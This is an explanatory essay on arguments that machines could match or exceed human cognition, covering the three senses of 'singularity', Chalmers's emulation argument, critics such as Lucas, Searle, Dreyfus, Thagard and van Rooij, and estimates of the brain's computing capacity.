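# Non-biological routes to surpassing human cognition: the evidence in singularity arguments and its critics

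## The singularity claim and the non-biological routes to it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. The phrase goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and adds that von Neumann still seems to have had ordinary progress in mind.

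Most later writers tie the singularity to machines that surpass human thought, and they name several ways of building one: ordinary software, software that borrows from neuroscience, chips laid out like nerve tissue, or a working computer copy of a particular brain. These routes are all non-biological because the resulting mind would run on a machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that people in the field usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before a singularity, not as the singularity itself.

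### Three senses of the word

The statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest detailed version of the singularity claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

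Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was superhuman only at designing machines would also start the loop. Present-day writers therefore speak of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI does some or all of the work of improving AI, and ask which parts of that work AI has to do. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs through software alone, one that also includes chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that adds chip manufacturing. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, which come from training new models, while chip production has the longest, which come from building new factories.

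Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its second sense at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He used it to mean a point at which existing models of the future stop working. The steady improvement of computer hardware led him to expect greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences at shorter intervals. He compared this to the difference between animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, and people, who run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would outpace people roughly as people outpaced animals. Good had described the same loop, but Vinge drew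 a different conclusion from it, that people living before the singularity can say little about what comes after. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt this as an opaque wall across the future.

The third sense comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to a general acceleration of technology, which he traces back through biological evolution and expects to end in a merger of people with their machines. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, unlike the mathematical singularity in the function y = 1/x, where y passes every finite limit as x approaches zero. The curve he expects has no break, and would look like a rupture only to people whose own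 minds have not sped up.

Many discussions conflate the three ideas, but Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His example is a forecaster who extends the historical curve of computing power to 2099. On a strong reading of Kurzweil, this method is sound because technology follows smooth curves. If machines smarter than people arrive before 2099, however, a strong reading of Vinge implies that the forecast is worthless from that date, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind better than his own. A strong reading of Good implies that the forecast is too low, because designers working at the speed of transistors would push progress above the old curve. Yudkowsky grants that the three ideas support one another in their weaker forms.

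If computing power kept growing at its earlier rate for decades after machines surpassed human cognition, that would support the accelerating change claim and count against the intelligence explosion claim, so it could not confirm "the singularity" in general.

The ambiguity began to matter in practice in 2026, when several heads of AI companies declared that the singularity had begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covered the best-known case. Altman's earlier wording was narrower. In an essay of June 2025, which Shivam quotes, he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this differed from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May of standing in the foothills of the singularity. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture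 at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) introduced the lecture by placing the world in the "early stages of the singularity". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark described a broad loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure allows better AI. Human scientists remain part of this loop.

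The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody making these declarations had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through the definitions himself and denied that the world meets any of them. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, so progress is not beyond control; that nobody has merged with AI through a brain interface; and that the future is no harder to predict than it was. Clark and Marcus could both be right about the facts, because Clark is describing the start of a process and Marcus is mostly testing for its end state.

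### Matching, exceeding and running away

Underneath the three senses lie three claims about machines, and each needs evidence of its own:

- **Matching:** machines can do what human cognition does.
- **Exceeding:** machines can do it better than any person.
- **Runaway:** once machines are good enough, their progress feeds on itself and accelerates out of reach.

Writers on the singularity often move quickly from the claim that machines will match human intelligence to the claim that they will exceed it. Vinge argued in a single sentence that if people can build a machine equivalent to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Chalmers gives this step a careful philosophical analysis in *The Singularity*.

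A mind that runs on a computer can in principle run faster than a biological one, and it can be copied. Kurzweil compares the speed of electronic signals, close to 300 million metres per second, with that of signals in mammalian nerves, roughly 100 metres per second, a ratio of about three million to one. He also notes that machines can pass a learned skill to one another directly, where people have to teach it through language.

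Vinge himself raised two reservations in his paper. First, a machine that matched human thought would run faster than people only if its hardware had power to spare; on weak hardware it would be, in his word, slow. Second, speed may be the less important kind of superiority. Vinge called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Evidence that a machine matches a person therefore gives fair support to the idea of faster and more numerous human-level minds, but much less to that of qualitatively better ones.

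A runaway requires more. Yudkowsky's MIRI post compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement in intelligence having to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each gain is only half as large as the last, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds twice the first. If each is 1.1 times as large as the last, then after 25 further rounds a single round brings almost eleven times the first gain. Even that might not feel like an explosion if the rounds are slow, since 25 rounds take about half a year at a week each but half a century at two years each.

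How much one improvement makes possible depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder, and the length of each round of improvement depends on such things as how long experiments take and how much computing power they need. Showing that machines match people would not determine either quantity, because a machine as good as the best engineers would face the same difficulties they do. The world already contains billions of minds that match human cognition, many of them working on better computers, and the result so far has been rapid progress with no loss of human control over it. Matching people still matters, because a machine that can do an engineer's work adds to the supply of engineers and can be copied faster than a person can be raised and educated. But a larger workforce produces runaway progress only if the extra effort keeps producing enough further improvement.

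Vinge described a world in which runaway improvement fails to occur, either because single neurons have far more computing power than most people believed or because the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right. Hardware becomes very powerful but then levels off, because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge tied this stall to machines failing to match human cognition, but it could also happen after they had matched it, if the design work became too complex for both machines and people.

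The three claims also need not come true in a fixed order. An AI system that was excellent at AI research but poor at much else might set off runaway AI progress before any system qualified as AGI.

### The brain in outline

Several of the routes borrow from the brain. A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other neurons. When their combined effect passes a threshold, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along a fibre to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike, and the size of this effect is the synapse's strength. Much of learning seems to consist of changes in the strength of synapses.

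Artificial neural networks, the basis of most current AI, are loosely modeled on the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable "weights", which correspond to the strengths of synapses, and adds up the results. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In most of these networks the units pass plain numbers to each other, but in a spiking neural network they exchange brief pulses whose timing matters.

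An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. Kurzweil uses the low end, one hundred trillion connections. The brain runs on about 20 watts. These commonly used figures are rough, as the tenfold range in the synapse count suggests. Converting them into an amount of computation requires assumptions about what a synapse does, so estimates differ enormously. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority's view of single neurons implied that they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

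### The routes

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. The network and interface routes include people, and he thought this kind of "intelligence amplification" was very likely a much easier route than AI alone. The purely non-biological routes are all versions of the first, and they differ mainly in how much of their design comes from the brain.

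| Route | What it copies from the brain | What its advocates cite it for |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional digital AI | Very little: simple units joined by adjustable connections, running on ordinary chips | Matching, exceeding and runaway; most current arguments for a runaway concern this route |
| Brain-inspired algorithms | Chosen principles from neuroscience, such as spikes or the replay of memories, on any hardware | Matching, by supplying abilities that ordinary networks lack |
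| Neuromorphic hardware | Physical organisation: memory beside computation, and signals only when something happens | Matching on something like the brain's energy budget; exceeding, through speed |
| Whole-brain emulation | One particular brain's structure and causal dynamics, closely enough to reproduce its behaviour | Matching, more or less by definition if it works; exceeding, through faster running and copies |
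| Other unconventional hardware (optical, analogue or quantum devices) | Usually nothing, though some designs share the brain's parallel operation | Exceeding, through faster or cheaper computation |

Genetic engineering, drugs and computers made from cultured neurons are biological routes, and they fall outside the subject.

The rows overlap. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* counts neural networks as a way of imitating the brain, which would put most of today's conventional AI in the second row. The useful dividing line is whether a design takes something specific from neuroscience beyond the basic network. A spiking network is a brain-inspired algorithm whether it runs on a laptop or a neuromorphic chip. The hardware routes differ in kind from the others, because a chip can change the cost and speed of running a program but supplies no intelligence without a program worth running. Good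 saw the attraction of brain-like organisation early. In remarks collected at organism.earth, he expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do a vast number of things in parallel.

The builders of a whole-brain emulation would need to know how neurons and synapses behave, but they would not need a theory of intelligence, because they could copy the brain's structure without fully understanding how it works. This makes emulation attractive as an argument that machines can match people, even to writers who expect ordinary AI to do so first.

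The evidence for and against these routes takes very different forms. Evidence on whether machines can match human cognition includes philosophical arguments that a machine could do what a brain does, estimates of the computing required, measurements of neuromorphic and other chips, and simulations of whole or partial nervous systems. Controlled comparisons test whether an idea borrowed from neuroscience makes an AI system more capable, and tests against people bear on both matching and exceeding human cognition. Evidence on runaway improvement comes from trend curves, expert surveys, mathematical models of the feedback loop and, most recently, measurements from inside AI laboratories of how much of their research AI now does.

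## Arguments that a machine could in principle match a brain

Some of the case for machines matching human thought involves no machines at all. It starts from what brains are and how they came about. In 2010 Chalmers put such a case into numbered steps, and a symposium on his paper later drew 26 contributions. The steps are these:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
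3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers deliberately excludes a lack of ability from this definition, so an inability to build AI would refute the argument.

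The step to AI is the claim that a machine could match human intelligence, and the step to AI+ is the claim that one could exceed it. The step to AI++ relies on Good's loop and on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Critics who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity can still apply the argument to a narrower ability, such as programming. If programming ability improves the ability to create better programmers, it could grow in the same way, and other abilities correlated with it would grow too.

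### Copying the brain

Chalmers supports the step to AI mainly with the emulation argument, according to which the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and the emulation would be AI.

Chalmers defends the premise that the brain is a machine by noting that every other organ in the body seems to consist of parts that follow physical laws. He defends the premise that people can emulate it by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. This supports the possibility of emulation but gives very little indication of how much computing it would need. Simulating a whole brain particle by particle could take an impractical amount, so the claim that emulation will arrive "before long" depends on a coarser model being good enough. This is an empirical question, and Chalmers treats it as one. When Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the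 brain might be too complex to emulate in any reasonable time, Chalmers answered with a rough schedule: a century to simulate cells, their connections and how those connections change, another for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He added that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science.

Copying a brain requires no theory of intelligence. Igor Aleksander, another contributor to the symposium, objected that building a superhuman intelligence would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work. Chalmers replied that researchers could first copy a brain by brute force and then learn how the mind works by experimenting on the copy.

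People who believe that a non-physical mind acts on the brain's neurons can reject the emulation argument's basic premise. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger kind. He also doubts that consciousness, if it affects behaviour, does so in a way that engineers could not reproduce, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

### The argument from evolution

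Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies a gap in this reasoning by describing two possible worlds. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, evolution can get from simple nervous systems to human brains through small improvements, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the second, Hard Intelligence, this takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligent beings.

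Our own existence may not show that intelligence was easy to evolve. This is because of an observation selection effect: anyone able to ask the question must come from a planet where intelligence did evolve, whether that was easy or hard.

Whether it shows this depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. One of them then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so she now considers heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she starts by favouring worlds that contain more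 people, so she considers tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns about her room. After learning about it, she considers heads and tails equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved does not favor either world. Under the self-indication assumption, the easy world is more probable by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ because it contains that many times as many observers like us, and this would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. A rule that yields such strong conclusions from so little evidence is hard to trust. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same rule also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one initially gives that possibility any probability above zero.

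Under self-sampling, other parts of the evolutionary record can still help show how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence on branches that split from ours long ago. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence only in their own ancestry, so these cases are evidence that evolving such abilities from a primitive nervous system was not very hard. It remains open how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system or to reach human-level intelligence, because nervous systems evolved only once, no other living animal has reached the human level, and an octopus brain may work in a way that would not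 scale up.

The timing of evolution on Earth gives some further evidence about how many very improbable steps led to intelligence. Imagine people who have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and suppose that we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful runs, every very hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end is about as long as the gap between two hard locks. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left out of about five and a half billion, so there cannot have been many hard steps in evolution. In one model by the economist Robin Hanson, if there were seven, only 21% of planets like Earth that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The same reasoning implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.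 But it limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was, so a single extremely improbable step remains possible.

Engineers might instead try to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time across all animals, and that simulating a billion years of their activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). The low end looks too low, since their own inputs multiply out to about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶, and they judged that another century of hardware progress would not close the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, because most of it went into things like immune systems and none of it was directed at intelligence. This might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or of 10²⁵, and Shulman and Bostrom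 found no good basis for choosing between those figures.

They conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation. That seems right for the claim that a machine could match a brain, but emulation gives much less support to the claim that a machine could exceed one.

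### From a match to an excess

A perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original, so more accurate copying cannot produce a system more intelligent than the cleverest person alive. For the step to AI+, Chalmers therefore requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Emulation is not extendible in this sense. Chalmers gives the similar example of having children, which reliably produces human-level intelligence but does not produce geniuses when done better.

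Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming all seem to be extendible. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, engineers could probably improve the algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers's evidence is mostly that people have managed to improve almost every program ever written. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit, and Chalmers answered that the step to AI+ needs only a small extension. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution had only recently brought humans to or near the upper limit of possible intelligence.

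An emulation could still help people find an extendible method, because researchers could run it faster, copy it and alter it. Writers on superintelligence put great weight on such advantages. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, lists six advantages of AI systems in general that grow with computing power. A copied brain would have some of these automatically and others only if engineers changed it.

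| Advantage | What it means for a digital system | Would a faithful copy of a brain have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models already take in several books in seconds | Only in proportion to how fast the copy runs |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power allows faster or more parallel reasoning | Yes, on fast enough hardware |
| Working memory and memorisation | Capacity can far exceed a person's | No, unless engineers alter the copy |
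| Substrate independence | The system can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Yes |
| Lossless replication | Engineers can copy, pause and restore both program and memories | Yes |
| Sharing of experience | Many instances can learn from one another's records, or pool the learning signal itself | Not directly, because merging two copies' memories takes knowledge that copying does not supply |

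Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar but longer list, which adds that software is easier to edit than a brain. It also separates three ways of being superintelligent: thinking faster, working as a very large and well-organised group, and thinking better. Almost all the advantages a brain would gain just by being copied into software are of the first two kinds. Chalmers does not count greater speed as greater intelligence, so on his definitions a fast emulation is still only AI.

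Even so, speed could matter a great deal. Suppose a copied engineer runs at human speed on a fixed budget. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has historically grown about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same budget would run the engineer a thousand times faster after about 17 years (1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985). For AI systems whose software also becomes more efficient, they estimate that the cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the same speed-up would take five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Both figures assume that cheaper computing makes one mind faster. But some steps in a computation have to wait for earlier ones, so the same budget may instead run more minds at the original speed.

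At a thousand times human speed, the engineer gets through a year of thinking in under nine hours. Suppose a project takes a human colleague ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for a factory to make prototypes. The engineer would do the thinking in a little over three days but still wait the full year for the prototypes, so she would finish only about ten times as fast as her colleague. If waiting made up half the project, she would finish only about twice as fast.

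Genewein and colleagues also concede some disadvantages of digital machines. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. They cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions partly because they communicate slowly, and that machines with fast connections may never need to. Training on human writing seems to pass on many human abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it passes on enough.

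### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. The theorem implies that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. A theorem-proving program is such a system. Lucas held that a person can see that the statement is true, and so can do something the program cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose later built on this argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

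The usual reply is that the person may not be able to see that the statement is true. It is true only if the system is consistent, and someone faced with a program as complicated as her own brain would have no obvious way to check that. Chalmers thinks the Gödelian arguments fail, but he argues that a machine could match a brain even if they succeed. On Penrose's account, the brain is still a physical mechanism, so if neurons exploit some special quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits it too. However, ordinary chips would then not be enough, and most of the routes that people are pursuing would fail.

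Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in the symposium, based on the theory of computation. He argued that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a higher computational class, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. If people are in the same class as ordinary computers, then so are mice, which means the class includes both mice and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of it.

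John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is about understanding rather than performance. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that a program could produce all the right answers without understanding anything.

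Searle assumes that the Chinese room performs perfectly, so his thought experiment cannot show that a machine would perform worse than a person. Chalmers sets it aside by measuring intelligence purely through behaviour, and points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The question of understanding matters far more to someone deciding whether to replace their own brain with a computer copy.

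### Bodies, skill and energy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. An expert driver or chess player responds to a situation in ways she could not explain, and she learned to do so by having a body and living among other people. The AI programs he criticised worked mainly from explicit rules.

Chalmers replies that Dreyfus could be right about rules and the brain could still be a machine, because its skills could come from networks of simple units with no written rules. The artificial networks behind most current AI fit that description fairly well, so this part of Dreyfus's criticism is now a much weaker argument about what machines can do.

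The point about bodies has held up better. Francis Heylighen made it in the symposium, and Chris Nunn made a similar point about culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and others to interact with, or simulate an environment along with the brain, though simulating both might take more computing than simulating a brain alone. An emulation of an adult would also start with the skills the original person had learned. A system trained from scratch would have to learn them, and only experiments can settle whether text and video can replace living in the world.

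The usual defence of machine minds relies on substrate independence, the idea that thinking depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. In a 2022 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Paul Thagard objected that all real information processing uses energy, and that the amount depends on the material. Two systems with the same organisation may therefore differ in what they can do in practice, so he rejected substrate independence as a reason to think that AI, or moving minds into computers, is feasible.

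Thagard's energy objection is weaker against the claim that a machine could match a brain than against the claim that such machines could then be copied and sped up. Evolution had to build a brain that runs on about 20 watts because an animal has to find its own food, but a machine can draw on a power station. If an emulation needed a million times the brain's power, it would draw 20 megawatts, which a single data centre could supply. A thousand such emulations would need 20 gigawatts, and running one of them a thousand times faster on the same kind of hardware would need about as much. Copying and speeding up minds could therefore take far too much energy to be practical, even if a machine could match a brain. Thagard's point also doesn't refute Genewein and colleagues' claim that AI is substrate-independent, by which they mean only that a program can run on any sufficiently powerful digital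 computer.

### Learning human-like behaviour from examples

The most technical objection concerns machine learning, which is how companies build AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable. According to a summary by Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem shows that the task is NP-hard without further assumptions about the class of models. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient solution, and the time known methods take to solve them can grow extremely fast as the problems get larger.

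The proof imagines a learner that receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. It has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, whose behaviour in a new situation s is acceptably human slightly more often than a random guess would be:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as the problem size n grows, though not too quickly. If 5 out of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the learner only has to beat that rate by ε(n). This is a very weak requirement, which makes a proof that it can't be met look more impressive.

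Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem that complexity theorists already know to be intractable. One is given examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One has to decide which is true. An efficient learner would make this easy, because one could train it on the examples and test the program it finds on new ones. If the program beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists, and if the learner keeps failing, there probably is none. Since the problem is intractable, no such learner can exist.

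Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a mismatch in this chain. The hard problem allows almost any pattern of examples that a computer can efficiently generate, but the learner was only supposed to handle examples of human behaviour. A learner might cope well with human behaviour and fail on patterns that no human would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

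He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that computers cannot learn to label those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that their idealised setting makes the learner's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replied that the setting removes some difficulties but adds another, because the learner has to cope with arbitrary patterns. He concluded that the difficulty of the idealised task therefore sets no lower limit on the difficulty of the real one.

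Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for how particular learning methods suit particular kinds of data, as image-recognition networks suit photographs. One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results are too scrambled to learn from. But people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper for this, and the task might be much easier for a learner that could see the written steps. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he allows that nobody may ever find a learning method that suits it.

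Even a repaired theorem would apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, so it would not apply to an emulation, which copies the brain's structure.

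## Estimates of the brain's computing capacity

The emulation argument leaves open how much computing a machine would need to match a brain. Several writers have estimated the amount in operations per second, usually as the first step of a hardware-parity argument. They then work out when an affordable computer will reach that speed, and expect human-level machines at about that time or soon after. The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the last step most strongly, writing in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

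The fullest survey of these estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, not the minimum needed. A more efficient design might need far fewer, so estimates of this kind can show that computers are powerful enough to match a brain, but not that they are too weak.

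### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job fairly well. About a million nerve fibres carry its output, and each one reports on edges or movement in a small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Moravec multiplied these figures:

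1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

In a paper of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the near-tie seemed to support the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were one in 3,000, the same match would imply that the brain's capacity is about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

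The estimate also depends on the quantity used for scaling. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In a later version, quoted in a Foresight Institute post, he scaled by weight and took the retina's processing circuitry to weigh 0.02 grams. Carlsmith cites a different estimate for the retina, 0.4 grams, which would lower the answer to about 4 × 10¹². Scaling by synapses would raise the estimate to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

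The retina also does more than Moravec counted. It adapts to changes in light, anticipates the position of moving objects and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Carlsmith estimates that these networks use 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per output cell, compared with Moravec's figure of a thousand. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on this range because the researchers had not established how small a network could make the same predictions. Reproducing a cell's exact spikes may also take much more computation than extracting the same useful information from an image.

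Kurzweil based his estimates on other parts of the brain. Software that locates sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second to do the work of perhaps 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement, needed about 10⁴ calculations per second per neuron, which gives 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

Carlsmith made the same kind of estimate using the visual cortex and an image classifier, and got between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He had to guess how much of the visual cortex the classifier replaces, even though the visual cortex does much more than name objects. He compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

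### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second, and then by the number of operations needed to capture the effect of one spike. Kurzweil's best-known figure, about 10¹⁶, comes from a sum of this kind. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and assumed that every connection can act once every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second:

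10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second

He also gave an upper figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular person's brain. This allows 1,000 calculations per event to cover complicated interactions in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals.

The doubtful input is the 200, which describes how fast a synapse could work and not how often it does. Spikes cost energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the human cortex can afford only about 0.16 per second on average. At 1.8 per second they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

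| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Product, in FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The low figure of one operation per spike assumes that a spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. In reality, the effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. One researcher assigns 40 operations to this, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to allow for other complications.

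A simulation of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. A very simple model of firing takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of the currents across a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s again. The range for learning is similar, because most learning rules neuroscientists propose need only a few operations per synaptic event. Adding the three ranges would triple the total, but Carlsmith ignores a factor of three in figures this rough. He also expects glia, the brain's other cells, to add little computation. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

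Estimates of the brain's computing capacity depend heavily on whether idle synapses are assumed to require no computation. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

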